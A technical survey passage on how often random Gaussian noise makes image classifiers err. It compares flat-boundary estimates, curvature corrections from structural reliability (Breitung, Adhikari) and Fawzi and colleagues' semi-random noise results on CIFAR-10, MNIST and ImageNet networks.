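Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed as the dimension d grows, so the noise in each coordinate shrinks and the error rate falls towards zero. Ford and colleagues keep the noise level in each coordinate, σ, fixed, so the total length grows with √d and the error rate for a flat boundary stays the same. Both results can therefore hold for the same classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a flat boundary, noise must be about 24 times as long as the adversarial change to cause 1% errors. If it is only five or ten times as long, errors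 should be extremely rare.

In the journal version, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also construct a case in which the gap disappears. As the dimension grows, the typical distance to the boundary approaches zero, and the probability that a random change causes an error stays above a positive constant. The first-order formula gives the same result when the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because the reliability index stays constant.

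### The flat-boundary prediction for Sutton's experiments

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes, and trained a separate network on each pair. They attacked every image and recorded the length of the smallest successful change along the attack's direction. Around each image where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks at 10 times the length.

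The attack succeeded on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images in a typical pair of classes. Random changes up to twice as large as the attack's caused an error for only 0.17% of those images.

The table compares their results at the greater lengths with those expected from a flat boundary at the measured distance. Each percentage is the share of images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

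| Dataset | Input dimension | Observed, 5 times | Flat boundary, 5 times | Observed, 10 times | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 13% | 0.002% | 57% | 99% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 5.1% | practically 0 | 36% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.6% | practically 0 | 41% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | not computed | not computed | 2.5% | practically 0 |

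Random changes caused errors far more often than a flat boundary would predict, except on Fashion MNIST at 10 times the length. The networks look surprisingly stable only if one expects a longer change to do more damage.

Much of this difference may arise because the attack overestimates the distance to the nearest error. If it overestimated a CIFAR-10 distance by a factor of 1.7, a flat boundary at the true distance would produce about one error in 2,000 random changes 10 times as long as the measured distance. DeepFool overestimated distances by more than that on a deep CIFAR-10 network. To explain the ImageNet result, the attack would have to overestimate the distance by a factor of about 12 on the images where noise caused an error. The Fashion MNIST result needs another explanation, because a shorter true distance would raise the 99% prediction further. For many of those images, the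 boundary must bend away from the clean image or the error set must be smaller than a half-space.

Several nearby stretches of boundary could also raise the error rate. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for them near each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They found the shortest misclassifying change they could, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. In many of these directions, the boundary was only slightly farther away than at its closest point.

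A single flat boundary can't produce this pattern. A line at an angle θ to the shortest route meets the boundary at distance ‖r*‖/cos θ, and the squared cosines for perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If the distances along all 50 perpendicular directions were equal, each would be at least √50, or about seven, times the distance to the nearest error. Some of the extra directions could come from boundaries with different wrong classes, and others from curvature. Random noise can cause an error at each additional crossing too, so the first-order estimate from the nearest crossing alone may be too low.

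Noise rarely produces an adversarial example, and this is sometimes taken as evidence of how common such examples are. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) argues that they must be a small subset of all possible perturbations, because otherwise a few random samples would find one. This is true of perturbations up to a fixed small length. If the CIFAR-10 decision boundary is flat, fewer than one in 10^190 of the perturbations up to twice the length of r* cause an error. The error set can still be large, as with the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described.

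The two research groups also disagree about the effects of training with noise. Sutton and colleagues found that even large noise in training did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack on CIFAR-10 and caused a large drop in accuracy. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement in robustness, and on ImageNet, training with σ up to 0.4 reduced accuracy on clean test images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured robustness. Sutton and colleagues measured the share of images on which an attack succeeded, which can stay high even if the nearest errors have moved somewhat farther away.

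### Estimating the error rate without an attack

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, predict the noise error rate without searching for the nearest error. Their simplest method approximates the classifier by a linear function at the clean image. In terms of the score difference f, the estimate for two classes is

p ≈ Φ(−f(x0) / (σ‖∇f(x0)‖))

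The fraction f(x0)/‖∇f(x0)‖ is the length of the first step that DeepFool and the HLRF iteration take towards the boundary. The estimate is therefore first-order and uses the gradient at the clean image instead of the boundary's direction at the design point.

With more than two classes, the linear approximation gives one flat boundary for each wrong label. Adding the error rates for these boundaries would count some noisy copies more than once, because a copy can cross several boundaries. Han and colleagues instead calculate the probability that a copy stays on the correct side of every boundary, which depends on the angles between the boundaries. In the earlier example of nine flat boundaries at distance 0.23, this calculation would determine where between 1% and 9% the error rate falls. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries of trained networks are far from perpendicular, so the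 angles matter in practice.

Their second method averages the scores and gradients over several noisy copies before applying the same formula. These averages give the linear function that best fits the classifier, in mean squared error, across the region the noise reaches. That region lies much farther from the clean image than the nearest error does, so a gradient taken only at the clean image can describe the classifier poorly there.

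Han and colleagues compared both methods with direct sampling of 10,000 noisy copies per image on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the averaged method was the most accurate, and the method based on the clean image's gradient was nearly as accurate. Both became less accurate as σ grew. Training networks to have smaller gradients also makes them more nearly linear, and for these networks the averaged method stayed accurate up to higher noise levels.

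Both methods are also much faster than sampling. For 50 images on one graphics processor, sampling took almost 20 minutes, the clean-image method 2 seconds and the averaged method 6 seconds. Han and colleagues describe their methods as 35 and 17 times faster, but by these timings they are about 600 and 200 times faster.

They also derive bounds on the estimation error when the boundaries are quadratic. With several classes, each bound is a product of curvature terms, one for each wrong label. If one boundary is flat, its term is zero and so is the whole bound, even though another boundary may be curved enough to make the estimate wrong. The comparison with sampling is therefore better evidence of the estimate's accuracy than these bounds.

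That comparison is uninformative about rare errors. Han and colleagues compare the proportions of noisy copies that keep their label, but proportions of 99.9% and 99.99% look almost identical even though the error rates differ by a factor of ten. At low noise levels, most images have a proportion close to 100%, so even the network's softmax score, its ordinary measure of confidence, appears to predict robustness well, although it doesn't depend on σ. Sampling also limits how small an error rate they can measure, because even if none of the 10,000 noisy copies changes label, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

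## How much does boundary curvature change the error rate under noise?

The first-order estimate, Φ(−β), treats the decision boundary as flat, but a trained classifier's boundary may be curved. If the boundary bends away from the clean input x0, noise has to move the input farther to cause an error, so the noise error rate p is lower than Φ(−β). If it bends towards x0, p is higher. Reliability engineers have used a standard correction for this curvature since the 1980s. In problems with a handful of uncertain loads and strengths, the correction often changes the estimate by only a few per cent. With 3,072 pixel values, it can change the estimate several-fold, and it also becomes inaccurate.

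### Principal curvatures

Let f again be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Near the design point x* = x0 + r*, a second-order approximation of f is

f(x) ≈ ∇f·(x − x*) + ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*)

H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of f's second derivatives at x*. The d − 1 tangent directions are perpendicular to r* and run along the boundary. Restricting H to these directions and dividing by ‖∇f‖ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures κi. The boundary bends like a circle of radius 1/|κi| in the tangent direction corresponding to κi.

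Now measure position from x0, with t the distance along r* and s_i the sideways distance in the i-th principal direction. If we keep only the sideways second-order terms, the boundary becomes a paraboloid:

t = ‖r*‖ + ½ Σ κi s_i²

Adhikari (2005), in *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions*, credits this simplification to a 1986 textbook by Madsen and colleagues. The boundary bends away from x0 if κi is positive and starts to wrap around x0 if κi is negative.

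The parabola used earlier to compare DeepFool with HLRF has one tangent direction. At its design point, the Hessian along the boundary is 0.87 and the gradient has length 1.07, so the curvature κ is 0.81. The distance ‖r*‖ is 1.69.

Like the reliability index, the curvatures do not depend on which of several equivalent functions describes the boundary. Doubling f doubles both the Hessian and the gradient, so the curvatures stay the same. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), a study of electricity grids, derives the curvatures from the second fundamental form, which describes how a surface bends. The resulting correction matches the one that structural engineers use.

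### Breitung's formula

Breitung derived that correction in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984):

p ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏ (1 + ‖r*‖κi)^(−1/2)

The product runs over all d − 1 tangent directions. We can see where each factor comes from by following the boundary sideways. At a sideways distance s in a direction with curvature κ, the squared distance from x0 to the paraboloid is

(‖r*‖ + ½κs²)² + s² ≈ ‖r*‖² + (1 + ‖r*‖κ)s²

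For a flat boundary, the factor in front of s² is 1. The density of Gaussian noise falls exponentially with squared distance, so along the curved boundary it follows a bell curve of width σ/√(1 + ‖r*‖κ) instead of σ. Curvature therefore multiplies the area under the bell curve by (1 + ‖r*‖κ)^(−1/2), and the factors for separate directions multiply together.

Engineers usually write βκi in place of ‖r*‖κi, because they measure curvature in standard normal coordinates. Dividing all lengths by σ multiplies all curvatures by σ, so the product is the same:

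(‖r*‖/σ) · (σκi) = ‖r*‖κi

Breitung's factor therefore depends on the shape of the boundary but not on the noise level. For the parabola, ‖r*‖κ is 1.37 and the factor is 0.65, so at low noise levels the error rate is about 35% below the first-order estimate.

The formula holds only when every ‖r*‖κi is above −1. At −1, the boundary follows the sphere around x0 that passes through the design point, so neighbouring boundary points are just as close to x0 and the factor is infinite. Below −1, neighbouring points would be closer to x0 than the design point is, which contradicts the definition of r*. A computed value below −1 therefore means that the search stopped at the wrong point.

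For a fixed boundary, the ratio of Breitung's formula to the true error rate tends to 1 as σ shrinks and β grows. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) includes an example in which failure occurs when the product of two standard normal variables exceeds β²/2. The exact failure probability is K₀(β²/2)/π, where K₀ is a Bessel function. The boundary is a hyperbola with two branches, each with a design point at distance β, where the curvature is 1/β. Breitung's factor is therefore 1/√2 for each branch.

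| β | Exact rate | First order, both branches | Breitung, both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.63% | 4.55% | 3.22% |
| 3 | 0.204% | 0.270% | 0.191% |
| 5 | 4.16 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.05 × 10⁻⁷ |

Breitung's formula is 11% too low at β = 2 and 3% too low at β = 5. The first-order estimate gets worse as β grows, and its error approaches 41%. Lowering the noise does not remove this error, because the estimate omits a curvature factor that is the same at every noise level.

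In routine engineering problems, the correction for curvature can be too small to matter. For a beam with two random loads, Du gets a failure probability of 4.054% from the first-order method, 4.098% from the second-order method, and 4.092% from a million simulations. For a composite beam with twenty random variables, the three figures are 0.0869%, 0.0878% and 0.0887%. Du concludes that the second-order method is more accurate in both cases, but in the twenty-variable case a million simulations have a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between any two of the figures.

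### Thousands of slight bends

For the earlier CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and the nearest error is at distance 0.233, so β is 2.326 and the first-order estimate of the error rate is 1%. Suppose the boundary bends away from x0 in all 3,071 tangent directions, with ‖r*‖κi = 0.001 in each.

The boundary curves very little in any one direction. Its radius of curvature is about 233, while the greatest possible distance between two images in pixel space, such as from all 0s to all 1s, is only 55. In a two-dimensional slice along r* and one tangent direction, the boundary would deviate from a straight line by 0.002 over a sideways distance of 1. Ford and colleagues' nearly straight slices are therefore compatible with this boundary and with one that curves equally in the opposite direction.

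Noise moves the input in all directions at once. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 sideways from x0, and at that distance the boundary has curved away by ½ × 0.0043 × 5.54², or 0.066, which puts it at 0.299 instead of 0.233. In units of σ, the distance rises from 2.33 to 2.99, and the error rate falls to Φ(−2.99), or 0.14%, about one seventh of the first-order estimate.

The same calculation works for unequal curvatures. Each s_i² averages σ², so the average displacement of the boundary is ½σ²Σκi. Dividing by σ gives the shifted estimate:

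p ≈ Φ(−(β + ½σΣκi))

The displacement varies slightly between noisy copies because the s_i vary. With thousands of independent terms, this variation mostly averages out, and in the example its standard deviation is only 0.017σ. The boundary is therefore at nearly the same distance for almost every noisy copy, as if it were flat but farther away.

Adhikari derived a fuller version of this estimate, which also allows for the variation. When the number of variables is large and no few directions dominate, the sum of the bends is itself approximately normally distributed, and the estimate becomes

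p ≈ Φ(−(β + ½σΣκi) / √(1 + ½σ²Σκi²))

The derivation assumes positive curvatures, but the averaging works for negative ones too. In the example, the denominator is 1.0001. The table gives the results of the first-order, Breitung and Adhikari formulas for the same image with other curvatures. In every case, the boundary is a paraboloid and the distance to the nearest error is the same.

| ‖r*‖κi in the 3,071 directions | First order | Breitung | Adhikari |
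|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.01 | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| all 0.001 | 1% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| all 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| all −0.001 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| all −0.01 | 1% | 50,000 (impossible) | 99.999% |
| half 0.1, half −0.1 | 1% | 22 (impossible) | 12% |

Curvature starts to matter once the values of ‖r*‖κi add up to about 1. In d dimensions, this takes an average curvature of only 1/(d‖r*‖), which for this image corresponds to a radius of about 700. Changing ‖r*‖κi from 0.01 to −0.01 raises the error rate from almost 0 to almost 1, even though the boundary still bends only gently, with a radius of 23.

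The last row has no shift, because the positive and negative curvatures cancel, so a prediction based only on their sum would be an error rate of 1%. The error rate still rises to 12%, because the total displacement from the bends now differs between copies. Its standard deviation is 1.7σ, larger than that of the noise along r*. Most of the errors come from copies that meet the boundary much closer to x0 than others do.

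### Why Breitung's limit is strained here

In the example with ‖r*‖κi = 0.001, Breitung's formula gives 0.22%, about one and a half times the true 0.14%. When all the curvatures are small, the product in his formula is close to exp(−βδ), where δ = ½σΣκi is the shift in units of σ. This is equivalent to moving the boundary outwards by δ and assuming that the error rate keeps falling at the rate it has at β. The tail of a normal distribution falls faster farther out, so the formula overestimates the error rate, and the shift of 0.66 here is large enough to make the difference noticeable.

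Breitung's formula would be more accurate with less noise. At σ = 0.05, β doubles to 4.65, the shift halves to 0.33, and the formula is only 13% too high. Breitung proved that the formula holds in this limit, where β grows and the number of variables stays fixed. Adding input coordinates with the same individual curvatures makes the formula less accurate, because it increases the shift without changing β. Image classifiers have a very large d, and their error rates are measurable only at moderate values of β.

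In 1988, Hohenbichler and Rackwitz proposed a formula that replaces β in the product βκi with φ(β)/Φ(−β). This ratio is the average position of a failure along r* behind a flat boundary. In the example it is 2.67, which lowers the estimate to 0.17%. Adhikari describes the formula as more accurate than Breitung's at low β, but it still doesn't account for the full shift.

Adhikari tested the formulas on exact paraboloids with 35, 200 and 500 tangent directions, for β from 0 to 6, and compared the results with averages over 10,000 simulated draws. The shifted formula matched the simulation with 200 and 500 directions. With 35 it was inaccurate, especially at high β, but a second formula that combines the shift with a product like Breitung's remained accurate. With 500 directions, no curvature exceeded 0.016 in standard normal coordinates. If we spread the curvatures evenly between 0 and 0.016,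 then at β = 3 the first-order estimate is 1,300 in a million, Breitung's is 3.7 in a million and Adhikari's is 0.38 in a million.

These tests show how well each formula handles a paraboloid. Adhikari says explicitly that the study does not investigate whether a real failure boundary resembles one. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) reports similar weaknesses in the common second-order formulas, which can do badly when there are many variables or when curvatures are small, negative or strongly uneven. Some also contain singularities. Any of these problems could arise with an image classifier.

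Computing the curvatures is also expensive. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, and Adhikari notes that obtaining accurate curvatures can be prohibitive when there are many variables. The shift needs only their sum, which equals

Σκi = (trace(H) − nᵀHn) / ‖∇f‖

Here n is the unit vector along r*. Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v with independent standard normal coordinates estimates the trace. Standard software computes each product Hv without building H.

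### What the distance alone guarantees

Both corrections use derivatives at a single point, and the true boundary may depart from the shape they predict before it reaches the region where the noise lies. Two extreme error sets show how inaccurate the estimates can be.

Suppose first that the classifier is correct everywhere within distance 5 of x0 and wrong everywhere beyond it. At σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy lies more than 5 from x0, so the true error rate is almost exactly 1. The first-order estimate, with β = 50, is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Breitung's formula gives no answer, because every ‖r*‖κi equals −1. Adhikari's formula gives about 10⁻⁵², because it replaces the sphere with the paraboloid that fits it at the design point. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 sideways from x0, which is outside the sphere but still on the correct side of the paraboloid, since the paraboloid extends sideways without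 end.

Now suppose the only errors lie in a ball of radius 0.1 whose nearest point is 0.233 from x0. The first-order estimate is again 1%. A ball of that size has so little volume in 3,072 dimensions that the true rate is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁰. Breitung's formula correctly lowers the estimate, since the boundary bends sharply away from x0, but only to about 10⁻⁸⁰³.

Without any information about the shape of the error set, the only lower bound on p is therefore zero. The upper bound is the probability that the noise is at least as long as r*. The squared length of the scaled noise vector follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which gives

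0 ≤ p ≤ P(χ²_d ≥ β²)

*Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (2020) presents the upper bound as a design rule by Chai and Leira, which assumes that failure occurs everywhere outside a sphere and so can never understate the risk. The bound's usefulness depends on the dimension. At β = 2.33, the bound is 6.7% with two variables, 14% with three and practically 100% with 3,072. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, it falls below one half only when the nearest error is at least about 5.54 from x0.

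Engineers have known about this dependence for decades. Adhikari cites 1979 work by Fiessler, Neumann and Rackwitz that used the chi-squared distribution to show that the same reliability index can correspond to very different failure probabilities in high dimension. The abstract of *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* makes the related criticism that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional problems but gives no indication of how accurate its answer is.

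Knowing something about the overall shape of the error set tightens the bounds. If the error set is convex, it lies entirely behind the tangent plane at the design point, so Φ(−β) is an upper bound on p. If the correctly classified region is convex instead, everything behind the tangent plane is an error, so Φ(−β) is a lower bound. Ford and colleagues found that the average of many noise-induced errors was itself an error. This fits a flat boundary and any other convex error set equally well, so Φ(−β) could still be far too high an estimate of p.

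A limit on curvature gives both upper and lower bounds if it applies at more than one point. At each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely inside one class's region, then do the same for the other class. They define the curvature of the whole boundary as 1 divided by the smallest radius of any of these balls.

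Suppose that this radius is at least 233 for a two-class version of the example. Then a ball of radius 233 touches the design point from the error side, and every point in it is an error, so p is at least the probability that noise lands in that ball. A second ball of the same radius touches the design point from the correct side, so p is at most the probability that noise lands outside that ball. At these distances the balls are almost the same as paraboloids with ‖r*‖κi = ±0.001, so p must lie between about 0.14% and 4.8%. Even for a boundary this close to flat, the distance determines the error rate only to within a factor of about 34. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about random noise likewise requires the product of curvature and distance to be at most a small constant divided by d.

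### Networks made of flat pieces

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, and the formulas above do not strictly apply to them. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function of the input within each one. Its decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces joined at folds. Fawzi and colleagues assume a smooth boundary. At a fold, the largest touching ball on one side has radius zero, so the curvature as they define it is infinite.

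The principal curvatures fail in a different way. If the design point lies on a flat piece, the Hessian and every κi are zero, so Breitung's formula reduces to the first-order estimate. If the design point lies on a fold, the Hessian does not exist. Neither result shows how the boundary behaves 5.54 away.

Very slight folds in the boundary can change the error rate. Suppose the boundary is flat and perpendicular to r* at the design point, but in each of the 3,071 tangent directions it has a fold just to one side of that point, where it turns away from x0 by 0.03 degrees. On average, a noisy copy would meet the boundary 0.066 farther out, as in the smooth example with ‖r*‖κi = 0.001. The error rate would be 0.14%, but the curvature formula evaluated at the design point would still give 1%.

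For a ReLU network, a useful measure of curvature must therefore cover a region about as wide as the noise. One option is to measure how much the gradient changes between inputs a typical noise length apart. Another is to average f over noisy copies of the input, as the second method of Han and colleagues does. For a paraboloid, averaging raises f(x0)/‖∇f‖ by exactly ½σ²Σκi, so their method includes this shift without computing second derivatives. In the fold example, averaging would raise the ratio from 0.233 to 0.299 and leave the gradient almost unchanged, which gives the correct error rate of 0.14%.

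In the fold example, noise along r* changes the ratio by about 0.1 from copy to copy, which is more than the 0.066 shift that the average has to detect. An analyst would therefore need about 100 independent copies to reduce the sampling error to 0.01. Pairing each noise vector with its opposite cancels this variation, so a single pair would measure the shift to within about 0.001.

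## How does robustness to random noise relate to worst-case robustness?

An attacker can choose any direction in which to change an image, while the direction of Gaussian noise is random. Fawzi and colleagues study the cases in between. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace S of the input space and look for the shortest change within S that alters the label. They call this change, r_S, semi-random noise. If m equals the input dimension d, S is the whole input space and r_S is the minimum-norm adversarial perturbation r*. If m = 1, the search is limited to a random line through x0, and the attacker can choose only which way and how far to move along it.

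### A flat boundary in a random subspace

With a flat boundary, a change r succeeds once its component along n, the unit vector in the direction of r*, reaches ‖r*‖. If r has to lie in S, the part of n perpendicular to S adds nothing to n·r. Only the projection of n onto S counts, which we can write as P_S n, and the shortest successful change points along it:

‖r_S‖ = ‖r*‖ / ‖P_S n‖

Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector onto a fixed subspace. We can therefore take S to be the first m coordinate axes and draw n at random from the unit sphere. The d squared coordinates of n add up to 1 and average 1/d each, so the first m of them add up to about m/d. This gives

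‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

An attacker restricted to a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as r*. In the CIFAR-10 example, where the nearest error is at distance 0.23, a change of length 2.3 within a random 31-dimensional subspace would be enough. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations are also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and mildly adversarial.

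They illustrate this with a subspace spanned by the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at many positions and sizes. The subspace has one dimension for every 228 in the image, so the law predicts a change about 15 times as long as r*. Adding a combination of these words made an ImageNet network label a picture "pineapple", although the picture looked unchanged. They acknowledge that the subspace was not truly random.

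The projection varies from one subspace to the next, and Fawzi and colleagues bound this variation. For a chosen small number δ, they define

ζ1 = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ2 = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))))

With L classes and flat boundaries, ‖r_S‖/‖r*‖ lies between √ζ1 · √(d/m) and √ζ2 · √(d/m) with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. At δ = 0.05, these limits are within about 13% of √(d/m) when m = 250, but they range from 0.31 to 33 times √d when m = 1. The range is so wide at m = 1 because a random line can be almost parallel to the boundary and cross it only very far away.

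### From a random line to a noise error rate

The case m = 1 gives the distance to an error along a random line, while p gives the error rate under noise of a fixed level σ. For a flat boundary, we can convert one into the other.

Let v be a random unit vector. In high dimension, √d · (n·v) is very nearly a standard normal variable Z. The ray from x0 in direction v meets the boundary at distance √d · ‖r*‖/Z if Z is positive, and never meets it if Z is negative. Gaussian noise moves the input about σ√d along such a ray, so it causes an error when Z is at least β = ‖r*‖/σ, which has probability Φ(−β), the first-order estimate. A line through x0 extends in both directions, so the probability that it crosses the boundary within σ√d of x0 is 2Φ(−β).

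Noise that causes errors at rate p therefore has length

√d · ‖r*‖ / |Φ⁻¹(p)|

Fawzi and colleagues' rule puts the required length of random noise at about √d times r*. This corresponds to β = 1, where the model misclassifies 16% of noisy copies. Noise 0.43 times that length causes errors on 1% of copies, and noise 0.21 times that length causes errors on one in a million.

If the boundary is not flat, a ray may enter the error set and leave it again before reaching length σ√d, so the share of rays that meet an error within that length is only an upper bound on p, ignoring the slight variation in the noise's length.

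The conversion also matches each noise level to a subspace dimension. A semi-random perturbation in an m-dimensional subspace has length √(d/m) · ‖r*‖, and noise with reliability index β has length √d · ‖r*‖/β. These lengths are equal when m = β², so noise with a 1% error rate reaches as far along the boundary as a semi-random perturbation in a subspace of only about five dimensions.

### The condition on curvature

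Fawzi and colleagues extend the law to curved boundaries between two classes. They define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of the touching balls described in the previous section. They then consider how far the boundary could depart from its tangent plane at the design point. In the worst case, the boundary is a sphere of radius 1/κ, curving either away from x0 or towards it.

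A semi-random perturbation meets the tangent plane about √(d/m) · ‖r*‖ to the side of the design point. At that distance, the sphere has departed from the plane by about ½κ(d/m)‖r*‖². As a fraction of ‖r*‖, the departure is ½κ‖r*‖ · d/m, and the law holds only if this is small. The theorem puts it in terms of

a = ζ2 · κ‖r*‖ · d/m

If a is at most 0.2, then with probability above 1 − 4δ

(1 − 0.625a) · √ζ1 · √(d/m) ≤ ‖r_S‖/‖r*‖ ≤ (1 + 2.25a) · √ζ2 · √(d/m)

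At a = 0.2, the factors in brackets are 0.875 and 1.45. The condition on a is the same as

κ‖r*‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ2) · (m/d)

The product of curvature and distance also appears in Breitung's correction. With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to each wrong label whose boundary is close enough to matter, and the probability becomes 1 − 4(L + 2)δ.

For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and m = d/100, a 95% guarantee requires δ of about 0.000012. Then κ‖r*‖ can be at most about 0.0017, so the touching balls at every point on the boundary must have a radius at least 600 times the distance from the image to the boundary. If the nearest error is at distance 0.2, the radius must be at least 120. For comparison, no two images in the pixel space are more than 388 apart.

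The theorem barely covers purely random noise (m = 1). With two classes and δ = 0.05, its guarantee holds with a probability of only 80%, yet it requires a CIFAR-10 boundary to satisfy κ‖r*‖ ≤ 6 × 10⁻⁸. This limits curvature to a value about 5,000 times smaller than 1/(d‖r*‖), the average curvature at which bending starts to change the noise error rate. The limit is so strict because, to reach the stated probability, the theorem must include lines that run almost parallel to the boundary. These lines travel so far before crossing the boundary that even a slight bend matters, whereas Gaussian noise of a fixed level never goes that far.

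The condition is also stricter than necessary for larger m, because κ describes the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary. A random perturbation combines thousands of directions, so the effects of bends towards and away from x0 partly cancel, and a network can follow the law without meeting the condition.

### Measurements on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on 1,000 images for each of four networks, with a new random subspace for every image. They used a method similar to DeepFool to find r_S and r*, then divided ‖r_S‖/‖r*‖ by √(d/m), so the result should be 1 if the law holds. The averages were 1.00 or 1.01 with m = d/4 and rose to between 1.04 and 1.10 with m = d/100, the smallest subspaces they tested.

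The table compares the results for m = d/100 with those for an exactly flat boundary, calculated from the distribution of the projection. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation across images. With only a few dimensions, the flat-boundary mean is above 1 because unusually short projections raise the average more than unusually long ones lower it.

| Network | d | m | Measured | Flat boundary |
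|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 784 | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

The measurements agree closely with the flat-boundary prediction, which Fawzi and colleagues take as evidence that the boundaries have limited curvature. On MNIST, random subspaces would produce almost all the spread between images even if the boundary were flat. The MNIST mean is slightly below the flat-boundary value, perhaps because the attacker can sometimes reach a different wrong label more easily within the subspace.

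The small excess on CIFAR-10 may matter, because a network can stay within 10% of the √(d/m) law even if the first-order estimate of its error rate is wrong by a factor of more than ten. The measured ratio exceeds the flat-boundary prediction by about 2% when d/m is 16, 3% at 36, 4% at 64 and 7% at 100. A boundary that bends gently away from x0 would produce an excess that grows roughly in proportion to d/m, as this one does, and the figures would fit an average ‖r*‖κi of about 0.0013. For the CIFAR-10 image with a first-order estimate of 1%, that curvature would lower the error rate to about 0.07%. This is only a rough indication, since an attack that works less well inside small subspaces could also explain the excess.

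The experiment doesn't include m = 1. There, even a flat boundary gives an infinite mean ratio, so an average would be useless, although the median is finite, at about 1.5√d. By the rule m = β², the eight dimensions tested on MNIST match noise with an error rate of about 0.26%, which is a useful level. The larger subspaces match much weaker noise than anyone would measure in practice. The 31 dimensions on CIFAR-10 match an error rate of roughly 1 in 70 million, and the 1,505 on ImageNet match a β of about 39 and an error rate below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The ImageNet results support a nearly flat boundary out to ten times ‖r*‖, but noise with a 1% error rate would reach 167 times ‖r*‖.

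*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the geometry of adversarial examples, explains robustness to random noise in a similar way. Networks' decision boundaries curve strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, so under random perturbations the networks behave much like linear classifiers. Low curvature in most directions is not enough to determine the error rate, which would require the average ‖r*‖κi to be well below 1/d.

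Random subspaces are also far from the worst subspaces of their size. Paiton and colleagues followed 100 random rays within each of the subspaces spanned by the directions in which they had found a nearby boundary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at least 60% of the rays met a boundary before leaving the permitted range of pixel values, compared with at least 40% on a conventionally trained network. At most half of the rays can meet a single flat boundary, so the adversarially trained network must have errors on several sides of the image.

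### Bounds stated in terms of the error rate

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, start from the error rate instead of the distance along a line. They fix the shape of the noise and look for the smallest scale at which the error rate reaches p. Their Gaussian noise can be stronger in some pixels than in others, and correlated between pixels. Write its covariance matrix as α²Σ, where the diagonal entries of Σ add up to 1, so that α is close to the typical length of the noise. For two classes, a flat boundary and p below one third, they prove that

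1/√(2 ln(1/p)) ≤ (α/‖r*‖) · √(nᵀΣn) ≤ 1/√(1 − √(3p))

If every pixel has the same noise level σ, the middle expression is σ/‖r*‖, or 1/β. At p = 1%, the bounds are 0.33 and 1.10, and the exact value is 0.43.

We can also write the bounds in terms of the error rate p. The left-hand inequality becomes p ≤ exp(−β²/2). At β = 5, this gives at most 3.7 in a million, while the true value is 0.29 in a million. The right-hand inequality becomes p ≥ (1 − β²)²/3, which applies only when β is below 1. So the theorem can guarantee that errors are rare, but it can't guarantee any minimum error rate once the nearest error is more than σ away. For equal noise and an exactly flat boundary, Φ(−β) is more accurate than either bound, but the theorem also covers unequal noise and, with some changes, roughly flat boundaries.

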